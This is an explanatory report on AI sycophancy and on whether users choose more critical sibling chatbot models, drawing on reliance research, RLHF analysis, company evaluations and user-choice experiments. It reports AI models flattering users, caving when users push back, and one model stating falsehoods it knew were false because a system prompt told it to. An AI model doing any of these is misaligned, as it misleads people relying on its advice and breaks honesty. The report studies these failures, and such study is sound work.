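# Do users choose the more critical AI model? Reliance, responsibility and interface design

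## What does it mean to rely on an AI that agrees or pushes back?

AI chatbots differ in how readily they disagree with users, and one company may offer versions that differ in this way. The difference matters most when a user is about to act. Suppose a baker is about to sign a five-year lease on a shop. She pastes the lease and her budget into a chatbot, writes that she is happy with the plan, and asks for a check before she signs on Friday. One version replies that the plan looks solid and adds ideas for the opening week. Another version from the same menu replies that the lease gives her no way to leave early and that she will run out of cash in month eight if sales are a third below forecast. It suggests asking the landlord for the option to leave after two years. She sees only one of these replies unless she asks both versions.

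This report calls the two versions sibling models, meaning models, modes or styles that one provider offers side by side to the same users. Pushback means disagreeing with or questioning a user's claim, plan or framing. The critical sibling pushes back more than the agreeable one. These labels are relative, so a model that is critical in one menu could be the agreeable one in another. Users who don't choose get the default model or setting. Some products also use a router, software that decides which model answers a given message, so one sibling might answer the baker's question about flour prices and another her question about the lease. LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, that some AI companies now give users a menu of personality settings, but that outsiders know little about how developers adjust agreeableness behind those settings.

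### Tone, willingness to disagree, and accuracy

The two replies to the baker may differ in tone, willingness to disagree, and accuracy, and people easily confuse the three.

In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) separate tone from judgment. In their example, a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise rate badly. The model can say that it sees the poem's appeal but finds serious flaws in it, or it can call the poem bad and the user wrong to like it. Both replies express the same judgment. The model can also give up its judgment and praise the poem, either warmly or curtly. To test whether common measures of sycophancy separate tone from judgment, the researchers took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They kept those that told the poster "you were in the wrong" and had a model rewrite them in a more receptive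 style, meaning language that shows a willingness to engage with the other person's view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the measures scored the rewritten comments as much more sycophantic. Such a measure could label a critical model agreeable just because it is polite.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, validating or flattering a user more than the merits warrant. If the baker's lease is sound, "this looks solid" is the right answer and isn't sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation called for correction or at least a qualification. Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, the MIT researchers whom LaMontagne interviewed, distinguish "numerical" sycophancy, in which the content of an answer moves towards the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, which consists of flattery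 and reassurance.

Accuracy is how often the AI is right, and a model can be wrong without being sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model gives the correct answer to a neutral version of the same question. A model that can interpret the termination clause in the baker's lease but approves the lease anyway is sycophantic. The baker would get the same reply from a model that cannot interpret the clause, but that reply would come from ignorance rather than sycophancy.

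More pushback also does not guarantee more accuracy, because some objections will be false, meaning that the claim or plan was sound. In an invented example, 30 of 100 leases have a serious flaw. An agreeable sibling objects to 6 of the flawed leases and 1 of the sound ones, so it is right about 6 + 69 = 75 leases. A critical sibling objects to 24 of the flawed leases and 21 of the sound ones, so it is right about 24 + 49 = 73. The critical sibling catches four times as many flawed leases but is slightly less accurate overall. Which sibling serves tenants better depends on how much harm a flawed lease does compared with a needless delay.

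In principle, developers can set an assistant's tone separately from how it treats the user's claims. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) created agreeable versions of an assistant using only written instructions, with separate rules for each. The strongest version was instructed to agree despite doubts and to back down whenever the user objected. But training can change both together. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Nature*, 2026, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues) showed that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

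### Reliance and its two errors

Reliance is acting on an AI's output. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure both, point out that people sometimes rely on systems they do not much trust. Overreliance means following an AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose the baker gets advice on 100 yes-or-no decisions over a year, and the AI is right about 80 of them:

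| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right (80)** | 72: appropriate reliance | 8: underreliance |
| **AI is wrong (20)** | 12: overreliance | 8: appropriate rejection |

The denominator for each rate is the total of its own row. Her overreliance rate is 12 out of the 20 times the AI was wrong, or 60%. Her underreliance rate is 8 out of the 80 times it was right, or 10%. Dividing the 12 by the 84 times she followed the AI gives a more reassuring 14%, but this measures how often following the AI led her to a wrong answer.

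The share of correct final decisions does not on its own show whether people can tell good advice from bad. The baker ends up right 72 + 8 = 80 times. She would also have been right 80 times if she had followed every piece of advice without reading it, but her overreliance rate would have been 100%. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the 22 studies they reviewed measured the accuracy of final decisions.

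Overreliance on an agreeable model will usually mean going ahead with a bad plan, whereas with a critical model it can mean dropping a good plan because of a false objection. Underreliance on a critical model can mean going ahead with a bad plan despite a correct warning.

### Automation bias

Psychologists studied these errors in cockpits and control rooms well before chatbots existed. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick divided the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows the aid's wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it.

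Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research, describes an experiment that produced both. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to track a target while watching gauges and a map. About half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the recommendation 3.92 times on average.

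Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. But the aid also caused mistakes that students without it hardly ever made. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the monitoring tasks tended to make more errors of both kinds.

One explanation is that people's attention is divided. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and linked automation bias with complacency, which researchers had usually treated as a separate problem. Complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A baker who has to fit out a shop by the end of the month is in roughly that position.

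### Trust calibration

The students in Skitka's study also show that trust and reliance can differ widely. They underestimated the aid, guessing on average that its directives were correct 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%. Yet when the aid was wrong, they still followed it most of the time.

Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which later work still draws on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust affects how much people rely on a system, but so do workload, time pressure and self-confidence. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, and it can lead to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off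 course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's abilities, and it can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See say that trust needs resolution and specificity as well as good calibration on average. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in ability, so someone who trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of a system at the right time. For example, someone with high functional specificity trusts one mode of an autopilot more than another, for good reason, rather than just trusting the autopilot as a whole.

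Specificity is probably the hardest of these to achieve for sibling models. The baker may have learned over many months that her chatbot is good at budgets. If she learned it from the critical sibling and a router now sends her lease to the agreeable one under the same product name, her trust is based on a different model's record.

According to Lee and See, people base their trust on a system's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Performance is the easiest for users to observe, at least when the system reports on something outside the user, such as an aircraft's altitude. But a chatbot that repeats a user's opinion will look reliable to that user whether or not the opinion is true.

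### When the advice is an echo

In the cockpit, the aid takes its own reading and the pilot compares it with the gauges. The baker, however, states her judgment first, and the AI responds to it. If the AI agrees and she signs, her behaviour doesn't show whether she followed the AI or her own judgment.

Researchers disagree about how to score such a case. Raees and Papangelis set out all eight combinations of a right or wrong first decision, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final decision. When the user and the AI are both wrong and the user doesn't change the decision, the traditional view counts this as overreliance. A newer view excludes it because it covers only cases in which the user and the AI initially disagreed. This view uses two scores, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also applies. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch when they were initially wrong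 and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep their decision when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

The baker might instead use a chatbot that always agrees with her. Her first judgment is right in 70 cases out of 100, and she never changes her mind. On the traditional view, she followed the AI in all 30 cases where it was wrong, so her overreliance rate is 100%, although she would have made the same 30 mistakes without a chatbot. On the newer view, both scores are undefined because they are zero divided by zero. Neither approach measures the effect of losing the objections that a more critical version of the chatbot would have raised.

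Agreement from an AI can make people more confident in what they already think. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, summarizes earlier experiments in which advice close to a person's own estimate raised their confidence even when it barely moved the estimate. People who agree with an AI's conclusion may also examine its reasoning less closely, according to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026).

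Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. The user starts with some evidence d₀, forms beliefs p(h | d₀) about the possible hypotheses h, and tells the chatbot one of them, h\*. An impartial source would reply with evidence d₁ drawn from the world as it is, and after enough rounds the user would arrive at the truth. A sycophantic source picks examples that would be typical if h\* were true. The user does not know this and treats them as independent evidence. Averaged over the hypotheses users might state and the examples they might get back, the result is

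E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀),

so users as a group are no nearer the truth than before. Each of them, however, grows more and more certain of whatever they happened to say first.

Suppose the baker thinks it 60% likely that her rent is fair, and the chatbot lists three nearby shops that pay about the same. If each such example is twice as likely to turn up when the rent is fair as when it isn't, the three together multiply her odds by eight, from 1.5 to 12, and raise her confidence to 92%. But if the chatbot picked those shops because they fitted her view, they aren't evidence that the rent is fair, and her confidence should stay at 60%.

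The argument assumes that the user is unaware of the slant and that the chatbot offers only what fits the user's view. Real exchanges may be more mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people which way they leaned on a range of economic choices, then let some of them discuss the choice with an AI. The AI made 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. The economists attribute this to users expecting some flattery and discounting it, while still taking in the information that comes with it. On that account, whether the agreeable sibling called the baker's plan solid matters less than whether it mentioned the missing exit clause.

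If the chatbot did not mention the clause, its silence works like the monitoring aid's. She asked for a check and took the lack of a warning to mean there was nothing to warn about, which makes signing an error of omission. The aid's lapses in the cockpit had nothing to do with what the students believed, but a chatbot's may depend on what its user believes, which would make the problem worse. In *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute gave three models from 2024 and 2025 the same content either as a question or as a statement of the user's view. The models showed almost no sycophancy when asked a question. Their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher when given a statement, and they agreed most when the user claimed to be convinced. The prompts were artificial single messages on matters without a clear factual answer, so the size of the gap may not carry over to leases.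 If models also agree more with confident users about leases, the users who are sure and mistaken are the least likely to get a warning, though they need one most.

### Why training on approval can produce agreement

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies and choose the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to give replies that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

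The early evidence of sycophancy comes from older models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users noticed that the model would endorse almost anything, including risky business ideas.

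Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training favors higher rewards, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and agreeing earns one unit more reward than correcting it. With β = 1, agreement rises to 54%. If the model initially agreed only 1% of the time, agreement would rise to about 3%. A small bias among raters can therefore cause many more false agreements when the model was already fairly likely to give either reply than when it almost always corrected the claim.

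The newest evidence suggests that raters are less biased toward agreeable replies than older work indicated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three large sets of human preferences and measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often widest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made unsound claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in one set, which consisted of votes by ordinary users of a public comparison site. In the set with the smallest overall gap, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims.

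The Meta team also found other sources of agreement. AI systems that grade replies during training can reward deference when their instructions stress values such as empathy or supportiveness. The largest effect the team measured in simulated use came from personalization. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. An assistant that has stored a year of the baker's hopes for her shop may therefore be less critical of her lease than it would be with its memory switched off.

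## How much do sibling models differ, and how many people have used the critical ones?

Anthropic has tested several of its Claude models for sycophancy and found clear differences. It is harder to find out how many people use a more critical sibling model when given the choice. The usage figures companies have released count people who used a slower or older model, and they may have had reasons unrelated to how much it pushes back.

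Conlon and Schwardmann's audit compared 102 models from different companies. But someone like the baker, who has one subscription, chooses among one company's models, so the differences between those models matter more to her.

### How often Claude was sycophantic in everyday advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a random sample of one million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, then identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. This would include "Should I take this job?" but not a general question about the job market.

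Another classifier measured sycophancy by checking whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It flagged 9% of the guidance conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of all guidance conversations, so these percentages imply that they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones (25% of 12% is 3%, out of 9%). In some of these relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, users asked for help reading romantic interest into ordinary friendliness, and Claude gave it.

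Claude's sycophancy rate was also higher when users disputed its answer, at 18% compared with 9% in other conversations. Arguing may not be the whole cause, since people who argue may also bring harder questions, and a longer exchange gives Claude more chances to give way. Still, the doubling is large, and it matches the ratio Anthropic later found between two of its models in a different kind of test. The baker might lose as much candour by insisting that her plan is fine as by picking the more agreeable model.

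### The stress test

Those rates cover all of Claude's users and don't compare models. For a comparison, Anthropic used two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, which it had trained partly on what it learned from the conversations. Its researchers had identified ways users argued Claude out of a first assessment, such as criticizing it or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and had built artificial relationship problems around them. For each problem, the model in training wrote two replies, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

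The company then ran what it calls a stress test. Researchers looked for conversations in which an earlier Claude model had given sycophantic personal advice, using those that users had shared by clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They gave the new model part of each conversation as though it had written the earlier replies, a technique called prefilling. The new model wrote the next reply, and an automated grader judged it.

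Taking over a conversation from an older model is harder than starting a new one. Anthropic compares it to steering a ship that is already moving. If the older model has called the baker's lease a great opportunity and apologized for mentioning the rent, the new model has to answer her next message with those replies in the conversation, where they appear to be its own. Models tend to stay consistent within a conversation, so early praise makes later criticism less likely.

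In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also did better across the other kinds of personal guidance, which the artificial problems hadn't covered. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts themselves weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. That reply is less sycophantic without being harsher, since it reassures the user about the texts before raising a point they hadn't asked about. In another conversation, a user who wanted praise for their writing eventually asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on it. Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, while Mythos Preview said it didn't have enough information to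 judge.

It is hard to tell whether users would notice a halved rate, because that depends on the starting rate. Someone who tried both models would soon notice if one flattered people in 50 of every 100 ordinary conversations and its sibling in 25, but hardly anyone would notice if the rates were 2 and 1 in 100. The stress test used conversations that had already gone wrong, so it measures how well a model recovers from a bad start, not how often it causes one. People who click a feedback button may also differ from those who don't.

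The test used conversations that earlier models had handled badly, which could also have biased the comparison. If some of those failures were Opus 4.6's own, the test overrepresented that model's weaknesses, and a newer model would look better even if it were equally sycophantic on average. This probably doesn't explain all of a twofold difference, but it could explain part of it.

Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because many other things change between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and staff checked a small subset by hand. A grader from the same family may overlook the kinds of flattery that family tends to produce. A test that counts only sycophantic replies also does not penalize false objections, so a model that told every user to leave their partner would score very well, at least with users who hoped to stay.

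Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are also successive versions of one product, so they are siblings only while a menu lists both. A user who picks Opus 4.7 because it is the newest version gets the more critical model without having chosen it for being critical.

### What later tests add

Anthropic's more recent comparisons come from its system cards, which are its reports on new models' abilities and risks. The company sells several lines of models at once, including Sonnet, Opus and Fable, and puts new models through an automated audit. One AI model plays the user in simulated scenarios and tries to draw out bad behaviour, and another scores the transcripts. The audit for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, ran about 4,100 sessions per model, based on about 2,100 scenarios. The sycophancy score covers unprompted excessive praise, agreement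 or contrition.

Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than the models before it, but it did worse than Mythos 5 on warmth and on "wet blanket", a measure of excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone. Sonnet 5, released in June, may show a similar pattern. Anthropic describes its sycophancy as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6 but adds a reservation about wet-blanket responses. If the more critical sibling models also tend to be colder, people who avoid them may be avoiding the coldness rather than the criticism. Usage figures alone could not distinguish between these reasons.

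Anthropic considers the audit scores useful mainly for comparing models, and they do not give a rate like the 9% in the guidance study. The judge scores every transcript for nearly every behaviour, including behaviours that were never likely to come up, so an average depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. The judge was Mythos 5, one of the models being compared. Anthropic has tested whether its models score a transcript more leniently when told that Claude wrote it, and Mythos 5.1 was the first since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, of 0.1 points out of 10. These results make crude favouritism an unlikely explanation for the scores, though a judge can still have the same preferences as a model it is scoring, even without knowing which model wrote the transcript.

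Mythos 5.1 flattered users less, but it was also less honest than other Claude models since Mythos Preview on a separate Anthropic test. The test used 904 prompts to check whether models would contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure from a user or from a system prompt, the instructions a business gives a model before customers use it. The decline came from system prompts. When one told the model to claim something false, such as that the moon landing was faked, the model often identified the claim as false in its reasoning but made it anyway because it judged the harm to be low. A model can therefore be more critical than its siblings in its developer's own app and still make false claims in another business's app if the system prompt tells it to.

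Choosing the most critical model in the range is also hard because the models rank differently on different measures. Opus 5 was already on sale when Mythos 5.1 came out, and it scored better than Mythos 5.1 on supporting users' independent decision-making and on being good for the user. Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents it as the strongest model yet on the behavioural audit as a whole. The audit also covers reckless use of tools and cooperation with misuse, among other things, so the overall result does not show whether Opus 5.5 flatters people less than Fable 5.1.

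### One model under two names

Some siblings do not differ in pushback at all. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its replies. They differ in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra filters against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but only vetted people and organizations can use Mythos. The same is true of the current pair, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on their system card, likewise finds no difference beyond Mythos's more permissive safeguards. When the first pair came out in June, Anthropic tested the alignment of Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar because the underlying model was the same. The baker would therefore have no reason to expect Mythos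 to read her lease more critically.

Conversely, two models can answer under one name. If a filter flags a message to Fable, a different model may take over the conversation. Anthropic tested this switch for Fable 5.1, with Opus 4.8 as the substitute in cybersecurity and Opus 5 in biology and AI research, and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures. A question about a lease is unlikely to trigger such a filter, but users whose work does trigger one can't fully rely on the displayed model name to predict how critical the next reply will be.

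### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

OpenAI's ChatGPT provides the longest public record of people choosing between models with different conversational styles. Much of it concerns GPT-4o, the default model before August 2025. Before releasing the overly agreeable update that it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI ran A/B tests that gave some users the new version and others the old. OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted on the programmer Willison's weblog, that the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it, although some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off. The test users did not see the two versions side by side, so they were not rejecting a more critical model, but their reactions gave OpenAI no warning of the problem.

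In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5 as the default for all logged-in users and as a single system that switches automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning. Paying subscribers could also choose the reasoning version from a menu. GPT-4o was no longer on that menu, and its users protested. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to keep GPT-4o for paying customers and to watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

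OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. Some of those users cared a great deal about it. When Altman appeared on a live podcast that February, a host remarked that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that other users were building their own versions through OpenAI's interface for programmers, where the model remained available.

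Users who fought to keep GPT-4o may partly have wanted the more agreeable sibling, though its notorious flattery came from an update that OpenAI had withdrawn nine months earlier. They praised GPT-4o's warmth, and their complaints about the newer GPT-5.2 included guardrails that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. One wrote that other models merely say "I love you", whereas GPT-4o had made them feel it. People who want this warmth from a chatbot may or may not also want it to approve their decisions, such as signing a lease.

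### Style settings in ChatGPT

In the longer term, OpenAI responded to the protest by letting users adjust ChatGPT's manner. They can choose a base style like "Friendly" and turn traits such as warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use up or down. OpenAI describes these settings as control over how ChatGPT feels to use, not what it can do.

These settings create sibling models that differ in tone, but it is unclear from the descriptions whether they also differ in how much they push back. Training a model to be warmer can make it more sycophantic, but a style setting works differently from retraining and may have a smaller effect or none.

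The default model's manner changes often. According to OpenAI, an update on 22 January 2026 made GPT-5.2 Instant, the quick version, more conversational, and another on 10 February made it more measured and grounded. Its successor, GPT-5.3 Instant, arrived on 3 March with fewer caveats, and its follow-up tone changed on 16 March. A user who never opened the settings therefore saw the default's manner change four times in under eight weeks. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, existing conversations continued with a newer model. These changes make it harder to count who has chosen which model, and they give users little chance to learn how readily their current model disagrees.

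### Copilot's Real Talk

Microsoft came closer than OpenAI to marketing pushback as a feature. In October 2025 it announced Real Talk, a conversation style for its Copilot assistant, which it said "challenges assumptions with care". Real Talk was optional and available only to signed-in adults in the United States. In the same announcement, Microsoft promised that the ordinary Copilot would also avoid sycophancy and would sometimes push back, always respectfully, so Real Talk offered more of what all users were promised.

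Microsoft launched Copilot's Real Talk mode in January 2026, according to the news site Windows Latest, and by early March had withdrawn it and archived users' conversations. The company told the site that Real Talk "was always an experiment" and that it had decided to build what it had learned into Copilot more broadly instead of keeping a separate feature. It said the trial had provided insights into what people want "when they want more than simple validation from AI".

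Microsoft gave no usage figures with this explanation, and we can infer little about demand from the withdrawal alone. A company might drop an optional mode because hardly anyone turned it on, because it worked well enough to belong in the standard product, or because maintaining two personalities costs money. *Request to Restore Real Talk Mode in Copilot* (Round Cat Rawlins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, mentions a vaguer explanation from a Discord message, that Microsoft had paused the mode to focus on other priorities.

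That post is one of the few descriptions of why somebody chose a critical sibling model. Its writer valued Real Talk because it pushed back, exposed flaws in reasoning and admitted what it did not know, without the patronizing tone the writer found in the ordinary Copilot. One enthusiast cannot represent other users, but the complaint about tone suggests that the ordinary Copilot could annoy at least one user while challenging them less.

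Real Talk differed from the standard Copilot in several ways at once, so even enthusiasm for it is hard to interpret. The reviewer at Windows Latest found that it reasoned before replying, showed some of that reasoning, wrote in a more human style and drew heavily on what it remembered about him. He reports that it criticized Microsoft when he asked for its opinion of AI in Windows, and he connects this to its memory of his interest in experimenting with Windows. This may not have been pushback, since a Windows hobbyist may well enjoy hearing Microsoft criticized. A mode that adapts to its user and speaks bluntly about third parties can seem critical while agreeing with the user on everything.

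Now that Real Talk is gone, most of the choices on these menus concern something other than how critical a model is. In spring 2026, ChatGPT's settings let people adjust tone and how long a model thinks. That autumn, Anthropic promoted Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 on ability, speed, price and safety. A customer comparing them can learn that Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and that a fast mode doubles the price. The baker would have to look beyond the launch announcements, or ask both models the same question, to find out which would be more likely to object to her lease.

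### What the usage figures count

Within days of GPT-5's launch, Altman released rare usage figures for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The share of free users who used one on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison took the figures to show how few people had ever used the old model menu to switch from GPT-4o to a stronger model.

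These figures are good evidence that defaults matter. Before GPT-5, people who wanted a reasoning model generally had to pick it from a list of names like o3 and o4-mini. On a typical day, 93% of Plus subscribers, who paid for access to that list, did not do so. Once the software could switch for them, their use of reasoning models more than tripled. Among free users it rose at least sevenfold, and since OpenAI reserved the new model menu for paid plans, most of that increase probably came from automatic switching rather than from users choosing a reasoning model. The increase among Plus subscribers is harder to attribute, because they could also select the reasoning version by hand, and many people try out a new product in its first week.

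A daily share also doesn't show how many people ever choose a model. If everyone used ChatGPT every day, a share of 7% could mean that the same 7% of people used a reasoning model daily and nobody else used one, or that 49% of people used one once a week, spread evenly over the days. Someone who switched models only for a decision like the baker's lease would barely affect the daily share.

Even an exact count of people who use reasoning models would not show how many chose a more critical model. A reasoning model may read the baker's lease more carefully and still approve it because she says she is happy with it. OpenAI has promoted these models for their reliability. In its notes on o3-pro, a slow and powerful reasoning model from June 2025, OpenAI recommended it for hard questions that justify a wait of a few minutes. The company reported that expert reviewers preferred it to o3 for qualities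 including clarity, comprehensiveness and accuracy, but did not mention disagreement with the user. The main drawback was the wait, which users do seem to mind. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's standard thinking time after observing that people preferred faster responses. Many of those who stayed with GPT-4o in early 2025 may have been avoiding a delay, or may never have opened the model menu.

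OpenAI's router also moved conversations to reasoning models when they showed signs of acute distress. These conversations further complicate the count, because the switch didn't depend on the user's preference or the question's difficulty.

The 0.1% figure for GPT-4o has a different defect. It is a share of all users, but OpenAI had restored this older, warmer model only for paying customers, so most users could not select it without paying. The figure therefore understates how many of the people who could choose between GPT-4o and a newer model chose GPT-4o. If 5% of users had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose, and if 10% did, it would be 1%. These paid-plan percentages are hypothetical, and either result would still be small. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the group at roughly 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users.

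The other 99.9% did not choose a critical sibling either. Most of them were using GPT-5.2, ChatGPT's default. By then subscribers could also make GPT-5.2 friendlier, so the 0.1% would not include people who got more warmth that way instead of using GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's usage is consistent with the idea that a model's position on the menu strongly affects how many people use it. In the summer of 2025, when GPT-4o was the default, fewer than one free user in a hundred used a reasoning model on a given day. Half a year later, when people had to pay for GPT-4o and then select it, about one user in a thousand chose it. Losing the default position doesn't explain the whole drop, because the model had also aged and its rivals had improved.

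## Which model do people choose in experiments?

Researchers can't tell from usage figures how many people want a critical model, but they can get closer to an answer by giving one model different sets of instructions and asking people which version they prefer. In the most direct test so far, just over half of participants picked the sycophantic version. In most other experiments, people used and rated a single version rather than choosing between versions, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers compared that version with.

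### A choice between three unlabelled models

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of people seeking personal advice. In the last, 500 American adults each described a situation in their own life and discussed it for three turns with each of three versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers randomly labeled Models A, B and C. One version agreed with the user and supported their views. A neutral version set out several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging version questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. All three had the same instructions on tone and formatting. Participants then picked the model they would most want to continue talking to.

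The sycophantic version won 273 votes, or 54.6%. The researchers' chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the votes depart from an even three-way split, implies that the other two versions got 125 and 102. The challenging version's share was therefore either 25% or 20%.

The researchers compared the winning version's share of the votes with the third that each version would get by chance. The share was far above a third but only just above half. With 500 people, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so the true share among people like these could be anywhere from 50% to 59%. Neither the order in which people tried the models nor the topic they discussed made a detectable difference.

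People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say that their choice understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said that its advice was the most objective. The two groups may have wanted different things from the conversation, and may not have disagreed much about which model gave better advice.

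Another study in the same paper makes this more puzzling. The researchers asked 228 people what support they would want from someone close to them or from an AI when discussing a personal situation. People valued understanding and validation much more from friends and family than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. If most people go to an AI mainly for advice, we might expect them to choose the version that advises best. But the survey may not predict that choice, because it asked about AI in general and respondents had not just spent three turns feeling understood by one.

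Someone choosing between only two sibling models, like the baker, has no neutral option, and the votes are consistent with a wide range of results for that choice. If everyone who chose the neutral version had taken the challenging one instead, the challenging version would have received 45% of the votes. If they had all taken the sycophantic one, the challenging version would have received only 20% or 25%.

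The experiment also left out ordinary GPT-4o, the model participants would have got by default, and offered three modified models instead. The researchers considered GPT-4o too sycophantic to serve as the neutral version, so they had it write a reply and then removed any validating language in a second step. For the challenging version, they added a hidden exchange in which a user tells the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. If the default is close to the sycophantic version, then 45% of participants chose a model less agreeable than the one they would usually get. That would be a large group, given how few people change models in ChatGPT.

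Ibrahim and colleagues are more pessimistic. They write that giving users a choice doesn't reduce their preference for sycophancy and that offering personality or style options is unlikely to be enough. They expect that preventing the harm will depend mainly on changing the models. Their result supports the claim about options better than the claim about preference. If more than half of users pick the sycophantic version even after trying the others, offering options will leave many of them with it. But every participant had a choice, so the study can't show whether having one changes what people prefer. The researchers suggest testing whether warnings or information about each model's style would change people's choices.

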